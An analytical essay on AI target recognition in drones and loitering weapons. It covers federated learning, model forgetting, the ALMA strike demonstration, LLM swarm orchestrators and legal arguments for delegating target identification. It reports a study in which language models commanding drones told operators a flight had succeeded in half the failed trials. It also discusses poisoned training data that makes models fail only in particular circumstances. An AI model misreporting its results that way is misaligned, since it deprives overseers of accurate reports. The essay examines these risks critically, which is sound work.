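Federated learning lets several sites train one model without sharing their images. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* says this appeals to armed forces because each participant keeps control of its sensitive data while contributing to a shared model. Scaleout developed the idea for drones in FEDAIR, a project in NATO's DIANA programme for new defence technology. Oracle, which supplied the hardware, reports that local command centres combined updates even when disconnected from central command. This design lets local centres create a merged model while central command is out of contact, so any check before use has to happen locally.

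The standard method is *federated averaging*. A server sends the same model to every site, and each site trains its copy on its own images. The sites return their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the server averages them, weighting each site by its share of the images. It then sends the merged model back to all the sites for another round. For each parameter,

w = Σ (nₖ / N) × wₖ

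where wₖ is the value at site k after training, nₖ is the number of images at that site, and N is the number at all sites together.

For example, one parameter starts at 0.2 at two sites. Site A trains on 900 images and the value stays at 0.2, while site B trains on 100 images and the value rises to 0.8. Weighting each value by the site's share of the images gives a merged value of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, which keeps only a tenth of B's 0.6 increase. If only B encountered a new type of ambulance, the merged model may barely learn to recognise it. A's weapons also now run with 0.26 instead of 0.2, although training on A's images did not change the value.

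Small shifts in many parameters can push a score across a threshold, although one parameter means little by itself. Before the merger, A's weapons might have given a farm sprayer a score of 0.48 for "rocket launcher". If the merger raises the score to 0.52 and the threshold is 0.5, the weapons will report a launcher because of images from a place where A's soldiers have never been.

Dilution also helps when B is wrong, because it would shrink B's mistake by the same nine-tenths. Equal weights would give B more influence and produce a merged value of 0.5, but each of B's images would then count nine times as much as each of A's. Engineers decide whose experience counts more when they choose the weights, and neither rule accounts for whether the images are informative or the labels are correct.

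Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua, Kellaris and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Object Detection*, tested the method on aerial images of seven military classes. They divided the training images unevenly among four simulated drones, which were really cloud servers, and ran ten rounds of averaging. They compared the merged model with models trained on one drone's images and with a model trained on all the images in one place. The measure was mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. It is not the percentage of targets identified correctly. The results for their best model were:

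| Class | One drone's images only | Merged updates | All images in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven classes | 0.467 | 0.714 | 0.732 |
| Tank | 0.642 | 0.835 | 0.830 |
| Soldier | 0.493 | 0.652 | 0.614 |
| Rocket launcher | 0.526 | 0.768 | 0.840 |
| Radar | 0.359 | 0.603 | 0.681 |

On average, merging recovered most of the benefit of pooling the images. Results for every class were better than with training alone, but those for radars and rocket launchers were noticeably worse than with pooling. The work comes from Sherpa.ai, which developed the federated learning platform used in the experiment, and covers a single dataset. That dataset has no separate class for civilians or their vehicles, so the experiment could not test whether merging makes mistakes about them more or less likely.

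Poor communications slowed training without noticeably reducing accuracy. With each site limited to 600 kilobits per second, training took 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 2 hours. Most of the delay came from the size of the model, because sending about 16 megabytes over such a link takes about three and a half minutes, and each site had to do it twice per round. That is fast enough for updates between missions, but hardly for a drone already approaching a target.

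### What happened in the Swedish air base test

In June 2026 Scaleout published an account of a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the set-up as two ground computers, called nodes, under a control system in the cloud. One node, ALPHA, was at the air base and had a stable link throughout. The other, BRAVO, was in a laboratory in Uppsala, and the testers first degraded and then cut its connection. This simulated a forward unit losing contact.

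While offline, BRAVO kept detecting objects and running "active learning" at full speed, and logged its detections locally. When the link returned, it sent the backlog in order of priority, starting with a signal that it was still working and any critical alerts, then drift reports, model updates and other data.

BRAVO most likely selected and stored examples for later training while its recognition model stayed the same. Hellander uses the term "active learning" in that sense when describing the company's system, and told TechRadar in September 2026 that a disconnected node runs its last approved model. But Hellander was describing the system in general rather than the June test, and other evidence suggests that BRAVO's model may have changed. The backlog included "model updates", which could mean changes that BRAVO had trained while offline. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ*, which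 retells a report by the technology site Ars Technica, describes nodes that can keep training after they lose contact.

It is also unclear whether a person approved any update during the test. Hellander describes a workflow that includes operator approval, but Tom's Hardware mentions no approval in June. The demonstration is good evidence that recognition can continue when the connection is lost, but very weak evidence that a disconnected node can safely improve its own model.

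### Changing the model during a mission

There appears to be no public demonstration of a weapon changing its own recognition model during a mission. West and colleagues are enthusiastic about rapid adaptation, but they call adaptation during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology". Hellander told TechRadar that onboard learning "exists in research", but that uncontrolled retraining mid-mission creates serious assurance problems. Small drones typically only run the model in flight, while retraining and approval happen on the ground.

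In its May 2026 brochure, Scaleout Systems claims that a drone that loses its signal mid-mission "continues learning", and that its updates merge automatically when it reconnects. This conflicts with the chief executive's account four months later. The brochure may use "learning" loosely for the collection of examples, or it may describe a capability that customers do not allow. Buyers would need to know which, because automatic merging would let one drone's unchecked experience alter other drones' models. Scaleout's software also ran aboard a drone in a Swedish strike demonstration in January 2026, but the Tom's Hardware account describes onboard recognition without any retraining in flight.

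Research on very small computers suggests that hardware limits will not prevent onboard learning for long. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) presents a detector designed to continue learning in the 64 kilobytes of memory that a microcontroller might have. On one benchmark, it learned a second group of object classes without getting worse at the first, though its overall precision was only 16.9%. On a harder benchmark with five successive groups, it forgot 66.7% of what it had learned, compared with 85.3% for plain retraining. These results are too poor for military use, but a drone's computer is far more powerful than a microcontroller.

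The lack of correct labels may be harder to overcome. A drone cut off from its operator can collect thousands of images, but nobody can label them. It can train only on its own predictions or on indirect evidence, such as whether an object later fired at it.

Some software adjusts itself in flight in a more limited way. A tracking program often updates its stored picture of a chosen vehicle as the vehicle turns or moves into shadow. These updates can lead the drone to follow the wrong vehicle, but they don't change the model that classifies vehicles as tanks.

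### Forgetting old classes

If the images used to update a model include no ambulances, the training does not penalise changes that ruin the model's ability to recognise ambulances. Researchers call a sudden loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*.

Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, measured catastrophic forgetting in a detector that finds drones in thermal images. They trained the detector on three public datasets in turn and kept testing it on the first, where its mean average precision started at 0.673. For the second dataset they used *distillation*, which penalises a new model when its outputs differ from those of a frozen copy of the old one. The score after that step was still 0.640.

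The third dataset consisted almost entirely of tiny, distant drones. Plain retraining on it cut the detector's score on the first dataset by nine-tenths, to 0.068, and the detector stopped finding large drones altogether. Its score on the new dataset peaked at only 0.083. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed 300 old images into the training, divided equally among four sizes of drone, the score on the first dataset stayed between 0.36 and 0.45, depending on how they chose the images, but the score on the new dataset fell to 0.064. They ran each version of the third step only once and used different training settings from the second step, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop on the first dataset.

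The network's trained parameters changed less in the disastrous third step than in the harmless second one, so someone approving an update cannot assume that a small change to the model will have a small effect on what it recognises. Only tests on the old classes will show whether the model still recognises them.

The same problem appears in detectors that must tell many classes apart. *CL-CLIP* (2026) tested detectors built on models pretrained on a very broad range of images. Several stayed accurate on new classes but almost completely lost the ability to detect old ones, so the paper scores the two groups separately. *C²Path* (2026) reports failures including confused categories, false alarms and missed objects from classes that an earlier method had learned. Confusion is particularly dangerous in a weapon. A model that can no longer recognize ambulances may miss one, but it may also label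 it as the most similar class it can still recognize, such as "truck".

Methods designed to prevent forgetting protect some classes better than others. *STAR-IOD* (2026) describes a method for aerial and satellite images that retained many classes well but still lost 19.1% on harbours and 11.5% on bridges, which were among the classes the detector had recognised least well from the start. If military models behave the same way, updates will most weaken recognition of classes with few good examples, which could easily include ambulances and other protected objects.

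### Learning from its own wrong labels

A system that labels its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose a model gives a certain type of tractor a score of 0.6 for "rocket launcher", and the system stores everything that scores above 0.5 under the model's own label. The next round of training then includes tractors labelled as launchers. The score for tractors rises to 0.8 without any new evidence that they are launchers, so more of them pass the threshold, and the round after that includes even more.

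This problem is worse when targets are rare. In the earlier example, most "tank" labels were false because trucks far outnumbered tanks on the road. If the model retrained on those labels, five out of every six new training examples labeled "tank" would be trucks.

Human labelling keeps a model from learning from its own guesses only if people judge the image for themselves. If the software fills in "rocket launcher" and a tired analyst presses "accept", the model then trains on its own guess as if it were a human judgement. Software that sends people mainly uncertain or unfamiliar images may also never show them the mistakes the model makes with confidence. Checking a random sample of confident labels would catch some of these mistakes, but people would have to review many correctly labelled images.

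Strike records can also feed a model's errors back into its training data. If a weapon mistakes a tractor for a launcher and destroys it, and the unit records the strike under the weapon's label, the database will list the tractor as a confirmed launcher. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues do not measure this kind of error, because both used datasets that came with reference labels. Their scores therefore overstate the performance of any system that has to label its own images.

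### Corrupted data

Training data can also be wrong because of a faulty sensor, a careless labeller or an enemy trying to teach the model something false. Errors planted by an enemy are the hardest to detect, because a corrupted model may behave normally in most tests and fail only in particular circumstances. Battlefield data always carry some of this risk, since the enemy partly controls what the sensors record. Social media images, which CSIS found were being used in Ukraine, increase the risk because anyone can post them.

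Federated learning makes some checks harder. Because the images stay at each site, the people who run the server cannot look through them for errors. The updates can also leak information about the images, so Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend further protection, such as *secure aggregation*, for sensitive uses. This technique lets the server average the updates without seeing any individual site's contribution, which also means that the people who run it cannot spot an update that is very different from the others.

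Scaleout Systems offers a tool that simulates corrupted data and hidden faults in federated models. Developers can use it to find weaknesses before deployment, but not to verify that a particular batch of battlefield images is sound.

### Safeguards and their costs

The basic safeguard against a bad update is a *held-out test*, which uses labelled images that the model has never trained on. The test needs a separate result for each class. If ten classes each score 0.80 and one then drops to zero, the average is still 0.72, which might pass.

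A model must correctly identify about 300 independent images of ambulances, without an error, before testers can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in 100 wrong. Three hundred frames from one video are not independent, because they show the same ambulance on the same day. A unit will often be unable to collect enough images under new conditions within 24 hours, and it cannot train the model on the images it reserves for testing. The test set also has to change with the seasons and the front line, or it will measure how well the model performs under outdated conditions.

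Shadow mode requires computing power for a second model, and Hellander points out that on a small platform every processor uses energy that propulsion, sensing and communications also need. A ground node can run both models more easily. Shadow mode also only shows where the two models disagree. A person has to work out which was right, and mistakes that both models make go unnoticed.

In a *staged release*, a few drones receive the update first and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. By contrast, Red Hat, a software company, demonstrated at a military exercise that a single operator could send updated models to an entire fleet with no outside connection. This is convenient, but it would spread a bad update as quickly as a good one. Staging takes time and leaves the force with two versions of the model, so two drones may label the same truck differently. It also tends to miss rare errors.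 If a new model makes one dangerous mistake per 1,000 objects and the first drones see 200 objects, there is an 82% chance that the mistake will not appear in the trial.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of a model, though this cannot undo a strike. Storing old versions takes few resources, but a drone that is out of contact will keep the bad model until it reconnects or lands. Rollback also brings back whatever weakness prompted the update. In a federated system, a faulty contribution may already have influenced every later round at every site. The simplest way to remove it is to go back to the last merger before the fault and discard everything the sites have learned since. Finding that merger requires a record of each model version and its origins. Scaleout Systems advertises a permanent record of this kind.

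Human approval depends on all these other safeguards, because nobody can judge a model by reading millions of parameters. The approver needs results for each class, enough time to study them and the authority to refuse. West and colleagues want certification rules that would let authorised units make limited software changes themselves. This would speed up updates but give a technical decision to people whose main job is fighting. Approving a model also affects how it will label every object it encounters until the next update. In a federated system, an officer at site A may have to approve a change learned from images that the system was designed to keep at site B.

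## Weapons tasked with a description instead of a named target

A recognition model matters more when a weapon is given a description of its target than when an operator has already chosen a specific one. If an operator has picked out a truck, the weapon's software only has to follow it, but if the order is to attack any rocket launcher in a valley, the model's labels determine what the weapon attacks.

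### Four kinds of order

When the order is to strike a specific object, a person identifies the target, judges that the law allows the attack and chooses the moment. The system flies the weapon and keeps the target in view. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros Technologies, whose winning design can fly itself to a target an operator has selected.

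An order to strike any object of a given class in an area leaves the system to decide which objects belong to the class and which of them to attack. A person sets the class, area and time, and has to judge beforehand that whatever matches will be a lawful target. Armies are already testing the search for targets. In June 2026 the Australian Department of Defence (2026) described a trial on Salisbury Plain in England, where American, Australian and British soldiers sent drones to a location. Software divided up the sector, and the drones picked out targets in the woods by themselves. A system that can find targets does not necessarily have permission to attack them. In its report on another British swarm test, in April, Janes says that in a real operation AI would control the swarm but humans would decide on any lethal force.

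The instruction *Strike whatever matters most here* also requires the system to compare kinds of target. The person supplies the kinds and their relative value, and the system ranks what it finds. But military value changes quickly. A bridge-laying vehicle may be the most important target in the area the day before a river crossing and much less important the day after.

*Achieve this effect* might mean "stop supplies from reaching the enemy along this road tonight". The person chooses the goal and any constraints. Unless the order rules it out, the system also chooses what kind of object to attack, which could be the trucks, a fuel depot or a bridge that civilians also use. Officers have long given orders like this to human subordinates, which is one argument for allowing them with AI systems.

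Accounts of the same test can differ on whether a machine chose the targets or carried out orders to strike particular objects. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video in which one drone led three others against three simulated tanks. The narrator said that the leader "will identify what needs to be hit". But according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, said that a human operator had designated the targets. In what seems to be its own announcement of the test, Auterion (2026) also describes one operator commanding three drones against three separate targets.

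### The ALMA demonstration

The clearest public example of a weapon tasked with striking whatever matters most in an area is from Sweden in January 2026. The weapon came from the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, and Scaleout Systems supplied the onboard AI.

People set the mission's parameters, including its priorities and a map of the drone's operating area, and someone pressed a button to start. The drone then searched a snow-covered test range for about 200 seconds. Using only onboard processing, it detected several objects, identified them and worked out their positions. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware reports that the whole mission took less than 320 seconds. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a pilot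 stood by throughout with a working link but did not intervene.

People therefore chose the place, the priorities and the starting time, while the drone identified, selected and engaged the target. The pilot could veto the attack. The figures leave up to about two minutes between the end of the search and the end of the mission, which is long enough to stop an attack if the pilot can see what the drone has chosen and check it independently. The lack of a veto is weak evidence that the identification was right, because a pilot who could not tell would also have done nothing.

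The demonstration shows that a small drone can go from search to strike without further orders. It does not show how often the drone would choose correctly, because it was one attack on a range where the organisers controlled what was there. The drone did not need communications, but the demonstration did not test losing them. BAE's release about the three-day event does not mention the strike, as TechRadar points out, so outsiders depend heavily on Scaleout, which sells the software, for information about it.

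Scaleout has explained its ranking method in more detail for a second demonstration, which Tom's Hardware treats as separate from the first. The drone in that test looked for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes software that gives every detected object a weighted score and keeps updating the ranking. If a higher-priority target comes into view, the drone can switch to it without the operator. An operator who was satisfied with the original target may have only seconds to notice the change.

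Ranking can also favour doubtful identifications. Suppose the score is a target's value multiplied by the model's confidence, and a launcher is worth 10 and a truck 4. An object that the software labels "launcher" with a confidence of 0.5 scores 5, while a truck with a confidence of 0.95 scores 3.8, so the drone would attack the object it had identified less reliably. A separate minimum confidence for attack would prevent this, but mission planners have to know that they need one.

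### An older weapon with a narrower description

Delegating the choice of target is not new. Israel's Harpy, a loitering weapon in service since the 1990s, can detect and attack radar emitters whose locations nobody knew at launch, TechRadar notes. Its operators are, roughly, ordering it to strike any object of one class in a given area.

Harpy differs from ALMA mainly in the description it is given. Harpy looks for a radar signal, which farm trucks and buses do not send out. ALMA's software had to tell several kinds of vehicle apart by appearance and then rank them by importance. Appearance is much less selective, because civilian and military vehicles can look alike.

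A radar signal does not prove that its source is a lawful target. Airports and weather services use radar too, so the target profile has to exclude their signals. A correctly identified enemy radar may also stand beside a block of flats, which the weapon cannot detect from the signal. Harpy is good evidence that armed forces will let a weapon select targets from a narrow class of objects, but it provides little evidence about whether they can safely extend this to trucks.

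### What a commander can limit

A commander who gives up the choice of individual targets can still impose limits in advance:

| Limit | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Attacks on objects that do not resemble the target | Attacks on civilian, friendly or surrendering vehicles that do |
| Area | Attacks in places the commander has excluded | Harm to civilians who enter the area, or straying when the weapon's position is wrong |
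| Duration | Attacks long after the commander's information is out of date | Harm from a sudden change within the period |
| Number of engagements | Endless repetition of one mistake | The first mistake |
| Priorities | A strike on a minor target while a better one is in view | A strike on a minor target when nothing better is in view |
| Abort conditions | Attacks when the sensors detect a listed danger, such as people nearby | Attacks when the danger is hidden from the sensors |
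| Action when the link fails | Unsupervised attacks, if the weapon has to return | Unsupervised attacks, if the weapon may continue |

The area and duration an order covers largely determine how many judgements the software makes. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to attack rocket launchers within a 25-square-kilometre circle of farmland (a radius of about 2.8 kilometres), where there are four vehicles of all kinds per square kilometre. The software has to judge 25 × 4 = 100 vehicles. Doubling the radius quadruples the area to 100 square kilometres and the number of vehicles to 400. At one error per 100 vehicles, the expected number of errors rises from one to four.

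The longer an order lasts, the more vehicles it covers. If one new vehicle drives into the original area every minute, another 120 will enter during a two-hour order, more than were there at the start, but the commander will still have made a single decision. A supervisor could not make up for the lack of individual decisions by watching. If a drone met 100 vehicles in a search as short as ALMA's, the standby pilot would have two seconds for each.

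Capping the number of engagements limits how many objects a weapon can strike, but not how many it assesses. A weapon with one warhead can hit only one object, but it may have to compare 100 objects to choose it. With several weapons, even the number of strikes is hard to control. If five drones share a limit of two strikes and jamming cuts them off from one another, none has an up-to-date count. The commander can solve this by choosing before launch which drones may strike, but a permission is wasted if a drone without one finds the target.

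A weapon can still attack a type of target that its commander ranked low, which is easy to overlook. If a commander ranks launchers first, command vehicles second and trucks third, and the area contains no launchers or command vehicles, the weapon will attack a truck. A commander who wants to spare the trucks has to leave them out of the profile.

An abort condition stops an attack only if the weapon detects what the condition describes. A rule such as "do not attack if people are within 50 metres" works when the camera can see the people. If they are inside a van or behind a wall, the weapon proceeds as if the area were empty.

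If a weapon is allowed to continue without contact, a person can no longer veto its attack once jamming cuts the link. Commanders should therefore give such an order only if they would accept it without a veto. They also need to know when the veto has been lost. The Pentagon's guidance for companies that build drone-tasking software, quoted by Breaking Defense, requires a realistic display of communications and autonomous behaviour to avoid "false assumptions of control".

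The effect of each of these limits depends on the place. The order that covers 100 vehicles in farmland might cover three in a desert, all of them military. A commander who does not know what else is in the area cannot tell how much of the choice of target the order leaves to the weapon.

### When an update changes what an order means

An order to attack rocket launchers covers an object if it is inside the set area during the set period and the model's score for "rocket launcher" passes the threshold. The commander sets the area and the period, but the score depends on the model.

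Suppose that on Monday the model labels six of the 100 vehicles as launchers. Engineers update it with new images overnight, and on Tuesday it labels eight of the same 100 vehicles as launchers, including five of Monday's six. The wording of the order is the same, but it now covers three new vehicles and no longer covers one of the original six. The vehicle no longer covered may be a real launcher, and one of the new ones may be a farm sprayer.

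The update may equally bring the order closer to what the commander meant, since a model also drifts from that intention as it becomes outdated. But an update can change what an order does suddenly, across many weapons, and without the commander's knowledge.

Scaleout's system could spread such a shift widely. Scaleout writes that updated models can go to single drones or entire swarms "without manual intervention". Where units merge their updates, an officer who repeats Monday's order could get a different result because of vehicles that another battalion saw. The company's chief executive wants several new versions a day, according to TecnoAndroid. At that rate, an order given in the morning could run on a different model by the afternoon. The model might even change after launch. The War Zone reports that in an earlier demonstration by Australia, Britain and the United States, drone swarms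 received updates to their targeting systems in flight.

The British Army's *Strength in swarms*, an account of the 2026 trial on Salisbury Plain, compares keeping humans in charge of a swarm to giving orders to a soldier. A soldier's idea of what a launcher looks like also changes with experience, but an officer can ask him what he would count as a launcher, and the soldiers in a battalion do not all change their ideas overnight. A drone pilot in the same trial described adding large numbers of images of battlefield objects to improve recognition, so a swarm that receives an order one month may classify objects differently than it did the month before.

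One remedy is to tie each order to a particular version of the model, so that an update suspends the order until the commander renews it. Staff could also run the old and new versions on recent images of the area and show the commander the images where their results differ. In the example there are four, few enough for the commander to look at each one. The comparison would not cover vehicles that arrive later, but it would give the commander some idea of what had changed before renewing the order.

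### Language models that turn intent into tasks

Large language models make it easier to give the loosest kind of order. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is running a contest worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" that turns spoken or written instructions into tasks for a group of drones and other uncrewed vehicles. In the launch announcement (DIU, 2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan says he wants commanders to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. He adds that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

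Plain-language commands leave gaps that the software has to fill. One sample command in the contest guidance tells vehicles to hold position and wait for further tasking unless "a threat crosses Line Bravo". It does not define a threat or specify how the vehicles should respond to one. A soldier would draw on training and the rules of engagement, or ask, but the orchestrator has to resolve both points from its own instructions, possibly while the link is down.

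The contest was still under way in November 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested the software live and considered whether it reduced operators' workload and could work with different vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will publish results only when the contest ends. Until then, outsiders can't tell how often the entrants' software misinterpreted an order. Lower workload is a poor substitute for that figure, because workload also falls when operators check less.

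A person might confirm the system's plan, as in a video that Scout AI (2026), an American defence start-up, released in February 2026. It shows the company's Fury model directing a ground vehicle and several drones. The commander stated an objective, Fury drafted a plan, and the commander approved it before anything moved. Fury then gave each machine its task and adjusted the plan as the situation changed. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others. TechSpot reports that in a Scout AI demonstration in which a drone blew up an unarmed truck, the final sequence ran without real-time human intervention.

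The commander approved a plan before any drone had found the vehicle, so the approval could cover the objective, the area and the kind of target, but not whether the vehicle the drone later found was the right one. The company says that a human stayed in the loop "for supervision", which amounts to a veto at most. Fury could also revise the plan after approval, so the machines may have carried out a different plan from the one the commander approved.

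*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a civilian system in which drones search for survivors. The operator sees the model's reasoning, the code that the drones will run and a short summary of the plan. The drones don't start until the operator explicitly confirms the plan, and if the operator rejects it, the system treats the reasons as constraints on the next one. This is a better basis for approval than a summary alone, though few officers could check code under fire. For an attack, pictures of the objects that the plan would treat as targets would be more useful, but they exist only after the search.

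Operators also need to know what happened after they gave approval. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) tested commercial and locally run language models that commanded drones, and judged each flight from instrument records that the models could neither read nor alter. In half of the failed trials, the operator received a report of success. The trials did not involve weapons, but the finding matters for systems like Fury, which ends its mission with its own assessment of the damage. A commander who relies on that assessment could believe that the drone hit the right truck when it hit another one or missed.

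## The case for delegating identification under existing law

Supporters of delegation believe the law already permits an officer to set a weapon to attack any rocket launcher in a valley, if the officer has good reason to expect a lawful result. They argue that international humanitarian law (IHL) binds people, whatever tools they use, and that none of its rules requires a human decision at each engagement. They add that jamming and speed can make such a decision impossible, and that a well-tested machine may harm fewer civilians than a frightened, exhausted soldier.

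### What the law requires, and from whom

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) replied to Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher both taught at the US Naval War College but wrote in their own names. They distinguish between the lawfulness of a weapon and the lawfulness of its use. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody could ever use it lawfully, for example because nobody can direct it at a military target. They accept that customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign treaties, would already prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons. The lawfulness of the others depends on how people use them. A weapon that sometimes mistakes farm sprayers for launchers might be lawful in a desert where only an enemy column is moving, and unlawful in farmland at harvest time.

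On this view, delegation moves human judgement to an earlier stage. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that people program even a fully autonomous weapon's parameters and decide to use it in a particular place. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a JURIST commentary by Elliot Winter of Newcastle University, quotes a similar argument from Tim McFarland, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland. McFarland finds no rules of IHL "which necessarily preclude a degree of reliance on machines", and expects weapons that can sense and respond to their surroundings to need much less direct human intervention. "A degree of reliance" falls well short of handing over the whole judgement. Winter puts McFarland in a minority among scholars and diplomats.

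The legal case for delegation depends largely on what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify its targets. If a two-hour search of the valley is a single attack, the officer who launches the weapon has decided upon it, and careful checks before launch may be enough. If each strike is a separate attack, somebody has to verify each target, and only the weapon is there to do it. Supporters can compare the search to a barrage of many shells, which armies treat as one attack. But the planners of a barrage choose where the shells should land, and the Protocol forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. The argument that the search is a single attack gets weaker as the area becomes larger and more populated.

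The duty to cancel an attack causes a similar difficulty. It applies when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a lawful one, but the commander can learn nothing more once the link has failed. On a narrow reading, commanders would benefit from knowing less. Supporters do better to argue that commanders must consider the likely loss of contact when they choose the weapon, and may launch it only where they can accept what might change before it strikes.

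Schmitt and Thurnher also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. That claim was doubtful even in 2013, when Israel's radar-seeking Harpy had been in service for years, and it is out of date now. Their distinction between a weapon and its use does not depend on that claim.

### Jamming, speed and staff

The first military argument is about staffing. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that a single Predator, a large remotely piloted drone, takes at least 55 people to operate. They also expected jamming and cyberattacks to cut weapons off from their operators, and combat to become too fast for people to direct.

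Military necessity gives states a reason to delegate identification but does not excuse breaking the law. As Schmitt and Thurnher explain, the rules of IHL already balance necessity against humanity. An army whose radio is jammed therefore cannot claim that necessity justified attacking an unverified truck.

The prediction about jamming has come true. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. A commander who refuses to allow this may lose the drone, miss the target, or have to use artillery, which cannot distinguish a launcher from a bus. But jamming does not make it necessary to continue a mission without human control, because a weapon can return to base when its link fails, as the US Army's new loitering weapons must.

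Interference can also misdirect weapons meant to overcome it. In May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, according to the Greek newspaper *Oikonomikos Tachydromos*. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* mentions Russian electronic interference with autonomous systems as one possible explanation, though nobody appears to have established the cause.

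Speed is the most persuasive reason to delegate identification in missile defence. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and first appears 15 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 50 seconds, whereas a decision about a truck in a valley is rarely that urgent. Navies have long used guns that can fire automatically at objects with a missile's speed and altitude. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* notes that such defences act alone only within narrow limits that people have set in advance.

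For ground targets, supporters need a broader argument about competition. Schmitt and Thurnher use the "OODA loop", a model in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side keeps the initiative, to argue that a force without fully autonomous weapons will "inevitably" fall behind. That is a forecast, and speed helps little if it leads to more attacks on the wrong objects. The War on the Rocks article accepts that Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but proposes that allies agree now on which judgements must stay human and redesign oversight around them.

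### Whether delegation would save civilians

Schmitt and Thurnher's most important moral claim is that a ban could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians. A machine does not panic or want revenge. An army that risks only hardware can also let a drone fly closer or wait longer before firing, whereas a soldier might shoot first out of fear.

Human approval is also an imperfect safeguard. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a US strike on a school in Iran that allegedly relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and human oversight failed to catch the error. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. Supporters of delegation can fairly cite this as a failure of human approval, but if the reports are right, the algorithm's identification was also wrong, and the school would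 still have been a target without human review.

A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer wrongful strikes. If a machine makes half as many errors per strike as soldiers do, but lets an army strike three times as often, wrongful strikes rise by half. Armies want these systems partly to strike more. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the British army's Asgard programme is meant to help deliver a "tenfold increase in lethality" over ten years. If that meant ten times as many strikes, the error rate would have to fall by 90% to keep wrongful strikes constant.

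Early experience does not support the claim that machines will spare civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the first American uses of targeting AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that the AI reduced harm to civilians, and reports that harm increased after the AI was introduced. The increase may have had other causes, such as a change in the number or kind of strikes. The early software is also a poor guide to what a 2026 model can do. The claim remains a reason to test these machines, but supporters still have to show that it is true of a particular weapon in a particular place.

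### Why a learning weapon might comply better

Hua (2020) argues in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that learning could help a weapon obey the law, though most critics see it as a reason to distrust the weapon. A learning system can process far more data than a person and adapt to surroundings its designers did not foresee. If it became better than people at recognising civilians, requiring a person to approve every attack, or to always be able to override the weapon, might lead to more civilian deaths.

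Hua concludes that it is far from clear that the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians sets a minimum level of human control. She adopts a test from another lawyer, Alan Schuller, based on whether it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with IHL. If it is, the law requires no further human control while the weapon operates, but the people who build and field it have to take their precautions beforehand.

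It is possible to predict that a weapon will comply with the law without predicting exactly what it will do. Hua's example of a learning system is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Even its developers could not have said which move it would make next, but they could be confident that it would beat a human opponent. Similarly, a commander might not know which launcher a weapon will attack, or by what route, but still have good evidence that it will attack only launchers.

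Hua proposes a stricter test than Schuller's, which she calls "optimal predictability". Because developers can often program a learning system to maximise the chance of reaching a goal, they might one day program a weapon to minimise civilian harm. Suppose two versions of a weapon achieve the same military result, but one strikes civilians in two attacks out of 100 and the other in one. Even if both counted as reasonably predictable, Hua would require the second, because military necessity cannot justify harm the attacker could avoid.

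The comparison with Go also exposes the weakness of the argument. Go has fixed rules and a result that the program can use to correct itself, but a weapon that destroys a farm sprayer may receive no such correction. Hua acknowledges that learning weapons can be unpredictable and that people may be unable to explain a weapon's decision even afterwards. Reinforcement learning, one of the methods she considers most promising, improves a system by trial and error in the environment where it operates. The errors are harmless in simulation but could kill people on a battlefield. Her argument is strongest for a weapon that learns from reliable labels, in simulation and between missions, and whose model stays fixed during combat.

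### From human control to human command

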